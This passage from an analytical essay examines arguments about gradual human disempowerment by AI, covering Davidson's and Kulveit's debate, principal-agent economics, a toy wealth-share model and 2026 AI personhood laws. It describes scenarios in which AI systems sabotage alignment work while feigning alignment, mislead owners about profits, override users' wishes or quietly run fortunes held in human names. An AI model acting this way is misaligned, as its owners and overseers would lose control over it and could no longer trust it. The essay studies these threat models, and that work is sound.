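If that happened, almost everyone could suffer absolute disempowerment, but at the hands of other people. The retention premise would be false because the influence would have returned to the owners. Rule by a few people may be just as bad for everyone else, but it would not mean that AI systems had come to control the future.

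Davidson thought there were coherent scenarios in which everybody loses power even though alignment has been solved. He guessed that they were a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Their absolute probability therefore depends on how likely those other outcomes are. Someone who puts them at 20 per cent together would put disempowerment of everyone at 2 per cent, which is not negligible. One of the paper's authors complained that Davidson's summary had held gradual disempowerment to too high a standard, since a risk can deserve attention without being as likely as the worst ones. Davidson agreed and edited the summary.

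In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz treats people's gradual loss of control as the default outcome, even if every AI system is aligned to its user and developer. He knows of no good proposal for preventing it.

### Would moderately misaligned AI stay that way?

In a middle case between solved alignment and power-seeking AI, AI systems do not seek power but persistently fail to serve people quite as they should. Davidson thought gradual disempowerment was most distinctive in this case, but he doubted that it would last.

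Davidson's reason was that people would put AI systems to work on alignment. Millions of superintelligent AI researchers, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as humans, would have years to work on it while the slower social process played out. If they were aligned well enough to make some progress, their successors would be better aligned and would make more. Davidson called this one of two "basins of attraction", states that things move towards once they get close enough. In the other, the systems are too misaligned to make much progress. They might be sabotaging the work and pretending to be aligned, in which case the danger is the familiar one of AI that seeks power.

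Carl Shulman, an AI safety researcher, made much the same argument in 2019 in the comments on Christiano's essay. Christiano had written that even if people failed, he expected them to solve enough of alignment to avoid the most overt failures, such as AI systems killing people. Shulman thought such intermediate scenarios were unstable. He argued that people with fairly aligned AI would immediately use it to make better aligned AI, and would largely undo harms like the manipulation that comes from Facebook maximising clicks. If they had already lost the power to undo such harms, they would keep losing power until they had almost none.

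Shulman could imagine a stable world in which AI systems controlled some countries and humans controlled others. For example, AI systems might take over the United States and China while Japan's AI assistants and robot army stayed under human control. Control would be mixed only between countries, with each country at one extreme or the other.

The commenter SoerenMind replied that a somewhat aligned system may aim at the wrong thing when people ask it to solve alignment. People could protect themselves by accepting only solutions they can check, but if they could check such solutions, supervising AI would have been relatively easy in the first place.

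This seems to be the weakest point in the argument for two basins. The quality of alignment research is hard to measure, so such research belongs with the goals that Christiano expected machine learning to serve badly. Systems trained on reviewers' ratings would learn to produce research that reviewers like. They would be neither solving the problem nor sabotaging it. Davidson considered a similar case, in which a system isn't motivated to help but doesn't hide what it is doing. He thought people would probably notice, and that their efforts to fix the problem could plausibly push the systems out of the middle ground between the basins. In Christiano's cases, however, people fail to notice because the measurements look fine.

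Alignment could also remain only partly solved because the problem keeps growing. Davidson himself suggested that alignment might get harder as AI systems become more intelligent and take on more complicated work. Suppose each generation of systems removes half the faults it inherits, but the harder work adds ten new ones. The number of faults then settles at twenty. If better researchers remove nine-tenths of the inherited faults, it settles at about eleven, and it falls to zero only if new faults stop appearing. Davidson could fairly answer that eleven small faults may not be enough to disempower anyone.

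People might also have a solution and not use it. One of the paper's authors expected safe systems to perform much worse than unsafe ones, so that anyone who insisted on safety would lose out to competitors. The world would then stay in the middle even though a solution existed. Earlier in the exchange, Davidson had accepted that competitive pressure to hand power to misaligned AI was a danger, though he didn't think three interacting domains were the best way to describe it.

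### What "aligned" means, and aligned with whom

Kulveit replied to Davidson that the debate needed a better definition of alignment. Under one definition, an aligned system does roughly what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. Kulveit held that gradual disempowerment could then happen without misalignment and without leaving a few people in power. He agreed with Davidson under a much stricter definition, in which the system carries out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would jointly want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

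Whether the self-driving tram system counts as aligned depends on the definition. It does what the council asked, so it is aligned in the first sense, which is close to the ordinary one of pursuing the goals that developers and users intended. It may well be misaligned in the strict sense, since humanity, if it thought clearly, would probably not want to leave its pensioners without any leverage. But under the strict definition, almost any lasting disaster in a world run by AI counts as misalignment, which makes Davidson's claim much less useful for deciding what to worry about.

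Davidson said that if AI met Kulveit's looser standard, he would still worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. Kulveit disagreed, arguing that AI systems in an institution will serve the institution, and that the person nominally in charge of a large state or company often serves it more than they control it.

He gave the example of AI systems that work for the American government. If they are aligned to the state in general, people will end up approving whatever the systems propose, and nobody will have real power. If they are aligned to a particular person, such as the president, the republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which both officials and citizens would resist. Making the systems loyal to the office and the law is a sensible precaution against rule by one person, but it could therefore help to bring about a state that no person controls.

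Davidson asked why the people at the top would not see a loss of control coming and change the systems' goals. He also asked why a system loyal to the state would not pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people. Kulveit's picture of present-day institutions doesn't fully answer these questions. Today, it is mostly other people, such as voters, shareholders and colleagues, who constrain a president or chief executive. If machines replace the colleagues and the voters lose their leverage, competition with other states and companies might still constrain the leader, but then the argument depends on how fierce that competition is.

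Kulveit's historical example was the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. Kings once had a good deal of say over these taxes and could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he no longer decides much about them.

Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed, and a later revolt removed James II. After the American and French revolutions, British kings gave up their remaining power at Parliament's request. The same commenter agreed that persuasion played some part, because most of the best writers were commoners and aristocrats read them. The court of Louis XVI tolerated Voltaire because no royalist was as witty. AI may not have the advantage those writers had, since people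 could pay for equally entertaining AI-made material in favour of human control.

The history of monarchy shows that a title can outlast the power that once went with it. It is less helpful on whether this can happen when nobody seeks power, because the parliaments and revolutionaries who took power from kings were seeking it.

Kulveit thought Davidson trusted consumers too much, because culture shapes what consumers want. He wrote that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan often influence right-wing American discussion on Twitter. They can even influence what Elon Musk thinks, though he is more than ten million times richer than the people who run them. Davidson answered that people will own the AI systems that produce culture, and that these ideas have generally reduced Musk's influence. If so, a powerful person can still adopt bad ideas, but the influence he loses may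 discourage others from adopting them.

### Davidson's case against himself

Davidson then tried to make the strongest version of the argument he was criticising. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of smaller firms adapting AI for particular markets. In this scenario, the AI systems don't seek power, but they spend part of what they produce on pointless goals of their own. People who use them still gain an advantage over people who don't.

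In this story, people's beliefs change to fit what they are doing. They decide that making paperclips may be a good use of resources if an AI wants to make them. They come to believe that AI systems deserve rights, that AI ought to succeed humanity, or that nothing beyond the next twenty years matters. Fewer of them want an AI that tells them what they are losing, so fewer companies sell one. Those who see the problem tend to avoid the AI business, and their share of the world's wealth shrinks. Others join the business and then change their beliefs to feel better about it. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that give their owner a tiny share of the benefit and keep more than 99 per cent for themselves. People get almost nothing they value out of the universe, even if nobody dies.

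Davidson thought this was coherent but doubted that such a large change would happen. He noted that cultures often change radically because an older generation dies, and he expected people to live much longer by then. One reply was that old people mostly lose their influence well before they die, as they stop working and fall out of touch, and that almost everyone would be in that position.

His second attempt assumed that alignment was solved. Companies know how to make a truthful AI but don't offer one, because customers prefer flattery and a truthful AI makes the company look bad. The companies then deceive themselves too, so even their owners have nobody to warn them. A few people still value the truth and use AI to keep their share of the world's wealth, but that share is less than 1 per cent and they lose every vote.

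He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still did not consider it a major threat. AI systems will have to be truthful wherever people can check them, and that truthfulness may carry over to questions people can't check. Employees would also have strong reasons to want truthful AI for themselves, and their companies could run it internally even if they never sold it. But good advice helps only people who ask for it and listen, and another commenter pointed out that political leaders already regularly appoint bad advisers.

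The two sides still disagree about how strong competitive pressure will be, and whether shareholders and officials will keep real power once machines do the work. They are closer on how the risks combine. One commenter said that if people stayed economically indispensable, even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic. One of the paper's authors agreed, adding that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens. If those governments held back because they needed their citizens, the same degree of misalignment becomes more dangerous once nobody needs them. In that case, Davidson's preference for treating misalignment as the main problem is no reason to ignore people's loss of economic usefulness. His optimism about culture also depends on the economic claim that people will continue to have much more money than AI systems.

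## Would the gains go to AI systems or to the people who own them?

Doing more of the world's work does not by itself make anyone more powerful. An ox that ploughs ten fields has no more say over the farm than one that ploughs two. Grace argues that AI systems that people own and do not pay would be in much the same position, especially if they also have no legal rights.

Grace argues that a person's power depends on their society. Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average American today, can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do this because he can buy a small piece of what a whole society has learned and built, not because he is cleverer than Alice. The size of his piece depends on things like whether he has a job and whether people listen to him. Grace expects a moderately superhuman AI to depend on society in the same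 way. It would sell its work rather than build up a private stock of inventions, and its gains from the sale would mainly be wages, which its owner has no obvious reason to pay.

Grace allows that an AI system writing advertisements without pay might find wording that sells the product and also slightly furthers some goal of its own. She also thinks AI systems might take power in the long run if they keep getting more capable and nothing else changes. The retention premise could therefore hold in the economy either because the law lets AI systems keep what they earn, or because they get some of the gains even when their owners are legally entitled to all of them.

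### If wages disappear

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of US national income for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so production mostly follows human wants. If AI systems do the work, labour's share falls towards zero.

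Under relative disempowerment, AI systems would make more and more spending decisions, until almost all economic activity went into things like vast computing centres that serve no human purpose. Under absolute disempowerment, they would also outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people couldn't afford necessities even though the economy looked rich.

A falling labour share does not by itself determine whether the gains go to AI systems or to their owners. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 to workers and 40 to owners. After automation it produces 1,000 and pays all of it to owners. That is a disaster for anyone who owns nothing, but people still receive all the income. Davidson made this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He thought the argument for gradual disempowerment needed AI systems either to earn and keep money or to make bad production and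 spending decisions on people's behalf. He did not see why competition would push towards AI systems owning capital, because a person can compete well by telling AI systems to make as much money as possible, without supervision, and still own the result.

Davidson also had an answer in case AI systems do earn wages. Suppose a system earns £10 an hour translating contracts and the chips it runs on cost £2 an hour to rent. Somebody will build more chips and run more copies until the pay falls to about what the chips cost. Each copy's wage then covers only its running costs, leaving nothing to invest. This is Thomas Malthus's argument that population grows until wages only just support it, except that copying software takes minutes. If AI wages stayed high anyway, governments could tax them at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people.

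A critic replied that the wage argument would also imply that corporations could never grow, because competition would push their revenue down to their costs. Yet some corporations earn more than they spend, reinvest the surplus and gain lasting advantages from their size. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall to subsistence, though he thought they might come pretty close. The comparison with corporations shows that AI systems could accumulate wealth despite competition. But a corporation's growth enriches its shareholders, and AI systems would likewise be accumulating wealth for their owners unless they had none.

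The same critic's point about tax seems harder to answer. An AI system has many ways to blur the line between consumption and investment. One that runs a factory could expand its data centre for its own purposes and record the expense as a cost of making more goods, leaving no profit to tax. Davidson agreed that this was a distinctive way to tilt an economy towards what AI systems prefer, and noted that it would be a problem even if nobody paid AI systems wages.

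### Can people own a share of whatever is new?

Davidson's case also requires people to keep their share of capital as the economy changes. Kulveit doubted that they could, and pointed to Beren Millidge's essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). Millidge argues from the history of landowners, a small class that held nearly all the capital in most societies before the Industrial Revolution and also ran their politics. Industry needed enormous investment, so landowners should have been well placed to profit from it, but within 100 to 200 years they were minor players at best.

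Millidge gives several reasons why landowners didn't capture most of the gains from industrialization. The valuable kind of capital changed from land to factories and railways, and most of the growth went to newcomers, who often started with a small loan and one mill and then reinvested their profits. A landowner might have tried to buy a little of everything, as an index fund holder does today, but an index mostly contains firms that are already large, and even now nobody can buy a share in every new start-up. Landlords had also been able to charge farmers almost all that a field would yield, because they could predict the yield. They didn't know what a cotton mill on the same field could earn, so the mill owner kept the difference.

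The comparison has limits, partly because some aristocrats did very well out of the change, including the Duke of Bridgewater, who built a canal to carry coal from his own mines, and the Grosvenors, who still own much of Mayfair. More importantly, landowners lost ground to other people, so the total wealth held by humans did not shrink when a mill owner overtook a duke. The same would be true if the founder of an AI company overtook a mill owner's heirs.

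Davidson answered that he was relying on AI systems to invest for people, much as venture capitalists do now, rather than on index funds. He thought this would fail only if the AI systems were fairly egregiously misaligned. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, however good their advice. But another reader noted that the same rules shut out AI systems at least as firmly. If only certain investors may buy into the best companies, wealth will concentrate among those investors, but they would not necessarily include AI systems.

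If everyone has equally good advice, people's shares of wealth might hardly change. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an essay predicting that everyone's AI adviser would earn about the same return, so everyone's capital would grow at the same rate and today's inequality would become permanent. By the same reasoning, the division of wealth between people and AI systems would not change either.

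Millidge thinks such a freeze would fail if even a tiny share of new value went to AI systems. If they received 1 per cent of it in each round of growth, people's share would shrink by 1 per cent each time, never recover, and halve after 69 rounds. He adds that the incumbents' real share of new value is probably below half. At exactly half, people's share would fall to about a thousandth of its starting level after ten rounds. But his estimate of the incumbents' share comes from an economy in which the newcomers are human, so it is weak evidence of how much would go to AI systems. His calculation also assumes that none of the value going to AI systems returns to people, though some would if people owned or taxed those systems.

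People who live off capital also need a state that protects it. Kulveit said that property rights feel very secure in Britain and America but exist only because the state enforces them. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does now. The reply was that a worker who loses her savings can still earn, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Davidson had suggested a partial remedy in which the state would give everyone a sum from taxes on AI, make them invest it, and let them spend only the interest. People would then no longer need a yearly payment from the government, but they would still need its courts to protect their investments.

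### Owners who cannot refuse

So far "owning" has meant holding legal title, which entitles the owner to the profits and lets her give orders. Her control depends on whether she can understand and refuse the decisions that people or machines make in her name.

Suppose Marta inherits a shipping line that an AI system runs. Every year the system proposes to spend the profits on ships, harbours and computing. Marta would like a dividend, but the system tells her that rivals would overtake a company that paid one, and she cannot tell whether this is true. After 20 years the line is worth 40 times as much, and she is still its only owner but has drawn only a modest salary from it. All the gains legally belong to her, but the system has decided how they were used.

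Ignorance alone would not put Marta in this position. Most shareholders today know little about what their companies do, yet they still receive a great deal of money. They can sell their shares, auditors check the accounts, and a rival may buy a company whose managers waste its profits. Marta would be much better off if she could sell the line for cash or hire a second, independent system to examine the first one's excuses. She loses control only if she cannot get better advice than the system's own.

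Millidge expects that to happen. Managers already know far more than investors about any one company and care more about it, so investors' power protects them from little more than the worst abuses. AI managers would be faster, harder to follow and better at coordinating with one another. He concludes that people could pass the practical point of no return long before they owned less than half of the economy. This threat is more serious than what happened to the landowners, because AI systems wouldn't need to own anything. But the AI systems advising the owners would also have to fail them, so Davidson's point about egregious misalignment applies here too.

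### Do cleverer agents take more?

Economists have studied Marta's problem for decades, and they call her the principal and whoever acts for her the agent. An agent who knows or does things that the principal can't see can sometimes collect an "agency rent", which is anything it gets beyond the least it would have accepted to do the job. For example, a plumber collects an agency rent by billing three hours for a repair he knows takes one.

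The economist Robin Hanson used this research against Christiano in a 2019 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. He read *What failure looks like* as predicting that agency rents would grow so much as AI improved that people would end up worse off than without it. Hanson found it easier to believe that rents grow in proportion to the value of the work, so that people who get twice as much out of their agents also lose about twice as much to them. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when the agent's actions are hidden, results are noisy, suitable agents are rare or agents can easily coordinate, but they have not found that smarter agents make the problems worse. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents, and the resulting rents are usually modest. Hanson gave the example of a rich twelve-year-old who needs people to manage a fortune,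 and argued that it is far from obvious that the child does worse by choosing more capable managers.

Edward V of England was also twelve when his uncle Richard, who was governing for him, took the throne in 1483. The boy was never seen again after that summer. But when Henry III became king at nine, his regent, William Marshal, won a civil war on his behalf and left him a kingdom. Though both guardians were very able, their aims, and whether anyone could stop them, mattered more than their ability.

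Stuart Armstrong's reply to Hanson, *And the AI would have got away with it too*, argues that rents stay modest in economists' models because institutions or rivals punish agents who abuse their position. The models assume, without showing, that institutions or rivals could also punish powerful AI systems.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the dispute in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They asked Christiano whether he was predicting enormous rents, and he said he wasn't. In his account, AI systems collect rents of an ordinary size and cause harm later, when they use what they have saved. Carlier and Davidson compare this to an employee who buys a gun with her wages and shoots her employer. The shooting harms the employer, but that harm isn't part of her wages.

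They also looked for studies in which the agent is more intelligent than the principal. After a long search and conversations with several specialists, they found two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. The perfectly rational agents that Hanson mentioned usually work for principals who know every action open to the agent, which Marta does not. A small change in the models' assumptions can also produce a very different contract, so results for salesmen and executives may not carry over to AI systems.

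Hanson objected that people can complain about untested assumptions in any area of theory, and that those who think AI is radically different from every other agent should have to show it. He has a point about the burden of proof. But hardly anyone has looked for findings about smarter agents, so the lack of them is weak evidence.

Some of the factors economists understand push AI systems' rents in opposite directions. Complex work that is hard to monitor tends to raise rents, and AI systems will do a lot of it. Competition between agents lowers them, and it's much easier to copy an AI system than to train another surgeon. Carlier and Davidson originally wrote that agents would inevitably extract some rent. They softened this after a reader, Wei Dai, pointed to a standard model in which the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and the agent gets no rent, even though the principal can't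 fully observe the agent's work. If a hundred copies of a system really compete for Marta's business, she can make that kind of offer.

Experiments so far show that the conflict exists, but not how large the rents would be. In 2023 Steve Phelps and Rebecca Ranson gave a simple online shopping task to agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the agents sometimes overrode the wishes of the people they were shopping for, according to a summary posted beneath Hanson's essay. Those models are now very old. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) proposes applying economists' tools to AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals, and to AI systems that delegate to other systems.

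Hanson and Christiano both thought that AI systems would become rich only through the rents they managed to keep. Hanson compared AI systems to slaves, whose owners took most of what the slaves earned above subsistence. Christiano wrote that a lack of intelligence isn't the reason computers are poor, and that "on the current trajectory computers just won't get rich."

### How much would they have to keep?

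A small model shows how much depends on this. Let AI systems hold wealth *A* and people hold wealth *H*. AI systems earn 20 per cent a year on what they hold and people earn 10 per cent. The systems keep a fraction *r* of their returns, and the rest goes to people as dividends, taxes or fees. The yearly changes are then

*A*′ = 0.2*rA*

*H*′ = 0.1*H* + 0.2(1 − *r*)*A*

Call the AI share of all wealth *a*. AI wealth grows at a rate of 0.2*r*, while total wealth grows at 0.1 + 0.1*a*, since everybody earns at least 10 per cent and the AI part earns 10 points more. The share grows at the difference between the two:

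*a*′ = 0.1*a*(2*r* − 1 − *a*)

The AI share therefore rises while it is below 2*r* − 1 and levels off at that value. If 2*r* − 1 is zero or less, the share shrinks from the start. The table gives results for a starting AI share of 1 per cent.

| Fraction of returns kept (*r*) | AI share after 50 years | After 100 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | over 99% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 78% | 80% |
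| 0.75 | 10% | 38% | 50% |
| 0.5 | just under 1% | 0.9% | falls towards zero |
| 0.25 | 0.08% | under 0.01% | falls towards zero |

If AI systems earn twice the human rate of return and keep all of it, they own half of all wealth after about 46 years. People are then 99 times as rich as they were at the start, so their disempowerment is relative, and many of them might not notice or mind. If the systems keep nine-tenths of their returns, reaching half takes about 61 years. If they keep half or less, their share of wealth doesn't grow.

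Davidson's tax of more than 50 per cent would stop the AI share from rising here, but only because of the returns chosen for the example. The AI share rises only if *r* exceeds the human return divided by the AI return. If AI systems earned 40 per cent and people still earned 10, the share would rise whenever the systems kept more than a quarter of their returns, and preventing that would take a tax of 75 per cent.

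The gap between the two returns matters just as much. If people can also earn 20 per cent by hiring equally good AI to manage their money, the AI share never rises, whatever the value of *r*. It stays at 1 per cent if the systems keep all their returns and falls if they keep less. Davidson has this case in mind, and it shows why the argument about investment advice matters more than the one about wages.

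Millidge's leak changes that result a little. If both sides earn 20 per cent, AI systems keep 90 per cent of their returns, and 1 per cent of people's returns leaks to the systems, the AI share of wealth settles at about 9 per cent. A leak of 10 per cent would raise that share to half. If the systems kept all their returns, even the 1 per cent leak would eventually give them nearly all wealth, though people would still own half after almost 350 years.

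The model leaves out a great deal. It ignores theft, conquest and the income that people spend instead of investing. Returns of 20 per cent can't last for a century, partly because high returns attract investment that drives them down. The model treats humanity as one owner, so it doesn't distinguish a world in which a dozen people own everything from one with eight billion shareholders. It doesn't explain how AI systems acquired their first 1 per cent, and it keeps *r* fixed, although parliaments could lower it and influential AI systems could try to raise it.

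It also counts wealth by legal title. All of Marta's shipping line belongs in *H* because she owns it. Someone who wanted to measure control would put the line in *A*, since the system decides where all the profit goes. The AI share of the same economy could be zero by the first measure and nearly 100 per cent by the second.

### What the law allowed in late 2026

US lawmakers mostly moved to keep AI systems from owning anything. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* counts bills in twelve states since 2022 that would declare AI non-conscious, deny it legal personhood or do something similar. Legal personhood lets a human or a company own property, sign contracts and sue. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee enacted such laws. AI was only part of the reason for Idaho's law, the first, in 2022; the bill's sponsor also warned of orangutans with legal rights and trees that own themselves (Liebman,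 *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, 2026). Tennessee's governor signed the latest of the four after the legislature adjourned in April 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026*, 2026).

These laws cover more than human rights for machines. Utah Legislature's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* defines legal personhood as the rights and duties of an individual or any other legal person, which includes the kind of personhood companies have. Under a Missouri bill described in KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026), AI could not own property or serve as a company manager or director, and owners or users would answer for any harm. Oklahoma's House passed a bill on AI consciousness 94 to 2 in March, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). A Kentucky legislator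 announced another in September that would also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability, as James reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

In a June 2026 poll of 2,585 people, 77 per cent of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control. Eleven per cent thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood. The Center Square reported the results in *Americans reject legal rights, ‘personhood’ for AI* (2026).

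Delaware was moving the other way. Its laws matter because 68 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had their legal home there in 2022. The Delaware Code lists the people and organisations that count as a "person" who may take part in a limited liability company. The list doesn't mention software, though it ends with any other "individual or entity". Government Technology reported that Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, said an AI agent probably couldn't start such a company under existing law. In July 2026 she and John Nay, who runs the legal AI company Norm Ai, proposed a new kind of company to fill the gap. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) calls it an Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC.

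An AIC would own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, with an AI agent as its manager and no human directors or staff. According to *AI In The Boardroom E5* (30 November 2026), by the law firm Fasken, each AIC would still have a member, a human or another company roughly in the position of a shareholder. The member would have to supply enough capital but would not be liable for the company's debts, except in cases such as fraud or failing to fund it properly. A committee of officials would decide which companies could join a 30-month trial. The bill was still waiting for the legislature to return in January 2027.

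Most of the criticism has been about liability. James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, told Delaware's governor that the plan could protect AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*. Patibanda-Sanchez has replied that the aim is to define who is liable, as WHYY reported in *‘Not putting brakes on’*. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank identified a difficulty with that aim in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split a business into many of them and leave very little money in each for anyone who sues.

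The plan's effect on the retention premise is less clear. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) warns that it would give an AI agent a corporation's rights in practice and start a slippery slope towards human disempowerment. Formally, though, the AI agent owns nothing, because the company holds the property and the member owns the company. The member is in the same position as Marta. If she can demand dividends or dismiss the manager, *r* may be close to zero. If she has promised to let the agent run things and can't judge what it does with the profits, *r* may be high even though no law has given an AI system any property.

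Some people would deliberately give AI systems property rights. Matthew Barnett argued in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that a misaligned system with no legal standing has a strong incentive to deceive the people who could modify it or switch it off. A system that wants paperclips and can lawfully earn money might simply buy them. Barnett thought people would lose little by granting these rights if alignment turned out to be easy, because aligned systems could give their income to people. A commenter objected that whatever the law forbids, an AI that wants something illegal will look for a way to get it. A paperclip-maker that may own property could make even more paperclips if it also got away with starting a pandemic. Barnett answered that lawmakers could choose rights that give the vast majority of systems more to gain from trade than from crime. He may be right about the incentive to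 deceive, but his remedy works by letting misaligned systems keep what they earn, so *r* would be high from the start by design.

Bans on AI property also have a gap, because an AI system can direct a fortune held in a willing person's name. That person may be content with the arrangement if the system pays well, and to a court they would look like any other wealthy owner with a very good adviser.

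## How capable must AI systems be for the gradual route?

The gradual route might require less capable AI than a decisive takeover, mainly because a system might need only the skills for its job. An AI system that directs a fortune in someone else's name has to be a good investor, but it doesn't have to design weapons, break into military networks or outwit an alliance of governments, as a system attempting a decisive takeover might. If the same is true of other jobs, AI far too weak to overpower humanity could still cause a catastrophe gradually.

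How much less capability the gradual route requires than a decisive takeover depends on what the AI systems have to surpass. A system might be better at a job than an unaided person, or better than a person who has the latest AI tools. AI systems might also collectively do most of the world's cognitive work, even if none of them is brilliant. These achievements could come years apart. Calculators, for example, have long been better than anyone at arithmetic but have not replaced accountants.

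### What extra intelligence is worth

Grace aims many of her objections about capability at a sudden takeover, but they also apply to slow gains. One is her point about Alice and Bob, that power comes mostly from society. The Manhattan Project, for example, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century, working on it. A system somewhat cleverer than von Neumann shouldn't be able to produce better weapons by itself, because the task is about a hundred thousand times too big for it.

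Extra intelligence seems to bring only modest gains within one society. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and AI systems may have little of these.

Grace finds two assumptions questionable that people who expect AI to accumulate power might make. One is that whoever has more control now will have an even larger share later. The other is that intelligence wins eventually, whatever each side started with. If Charlotte is cleverer than David, but David has more money and more friends, the first assumption favours David and the second favours Charlotte. The argument for gradual accumulation can't begin with the first assumption, because people own almost everything at the start.

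The earnings figures are weak evidence about AI, though, because a person with an IQ of 130 can't make ten thousand copies of herself or work around the clock. Grace also guesses that AI systems would easily beat people at absorbing society's knowledge and at coordinating, which could leave them better placed than a comparison of individual intelligence suggests. AI systems would still need people to employ them, listen to them and grant them rights. That is a serious obstacle for a system plotting a coup, but a smaller one on the gradual route, where people hand over roles willingly, though this doesn't settle who keeps the proceeds.

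### A person with good tools

An employer considering an AI agent for a job will compare it with a person who has good software. In Grace's example, an AI agent that made pictures would work much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 with an image generator. She argues that a smaller gap puts less pressure on employers to hand over control. People would then lose control more slowly and could more easily resist losing it, for example by subsidising human involvement, though she doesn't infer that people will stay ahead.

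Agents would keep some advantages over people with tools. Developers might not be able to build an equivalent tool, and an agent can fit each step to the final goal. Agents also save the time a person would spend consulting a tool, which matters mostly for small, quick decisions. Being good at mental arithmetic may help someone buy cheaper groceries, for example, but it helps less with choosing a mortgage, because people will use a calculator for that. Grace therefore imagines agents doing well in fast-moving work while people with tools do large, one-off tasks such as advanced science. By this reasoning, the imaginary system Gannet had an advantage at disconnecting users during a power cut, but the ministry's eleven analysts could have used its forecasts to write the rules themselves.

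A reader commented on her essay that if AI is better than a person, two AI systems will beat a person paired with one. In a 2005 online chess tournament, two amateurs using ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had computers, but today a person who overrules a top chess program usually makes its play worse. A person with tools can therefore be the best choice for some years and later do worse than the tools alone.

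Some tasks leave little room for anyone to improve. Nobody can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, forks are already about as good as they can be, and chaos limits how far ahead even a perfect forecaster could predict the weather. Contests leave more room, since each side gains by being better than the other, but the gains may cancel out. Grace imagines incredible AI prosecutors facing incredible AI defence lawyers, with the same results as before. The verdicts might not change, but both sides would have replaced their human lawyers, and neither could go back without putting itself at a disadvantage. Limited room for improvement therefore caps the benefit of using AI, but does not necessarily keep humans doing the work.

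Her more direct objection, about trust, is that AI systems make worse employees because people don't understand them well enough to know what the systems value. A slightly misaligned system does the job worse, and even an aligned one is a risk to an employer who can't check that it is aligned.

An AI agent can be slightly worse than a person with tools and still get the job if it is better value to an employer who bears only a small part of the risk. Suppose a loan officer with good tools makes decisions worth £100,000 a year to a bank and costs £40,000. An AI agent's decisions are worth only £95,000, but it costs £5,000, so the bank gains £30,000 a year by switching. If a betrayal by the agent would cost the bank £3 million, switching pays as long as the yearly chance of one is below 1 per cent. Now suppose the betrayal would also cost other people £30 million. A bank that counted their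 losses would switch only if the chance were below about 0.09 per cent, but the bank has little reason to count them.

### How much of the work?

Grace argues that the total amount of AI labour matters more than the ability of any one system. AI systems that were together only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million present-day civilisations. It also matters how much of that labour serves the systems' own goals and how much goes into gaining power. In her more hopeful scenario, AI comes to supply most of the world's cognitive work only after several decades, and by then people have long experience dealing with its attempts to gain power.

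How soon AI does more than half of all cognitive work depends heavily on how fast its output grows. If AI starts with 1 per cent of the work and doubles its output every year while human work stays constant, it passes half in under seven years. If its output doubles every five years, it takes about 33 years.

The gradual route needs AI agents that are better value than people using AI tools, at least in the roles that matter most. If an agent is only better than an unaided person, that person can use the AI as a tool and keep making the decisions. Whether AI must also do most of the world's cognitive work depends on the version of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues' version requires AI to do nearly that much, since people keep their leverage for as long as the economy can't run without them. Christiano's influence-seekers could begin with far less, because a few thousand posts in ministries,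 banks and power companies carry a great deal of influence. But if people still did nearly all the other work, they would have the skills and resources to take those posts back, so even Christiano's version probably needs AI to do a large share of the work before people's loss of influence becomes permanent.

The gradual route requires less capability from each AI system than a decisive takeover does, but it requires adequate systems in many more places. A lending system, for example, only needs to be competent at lending.

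### A threshold that moves

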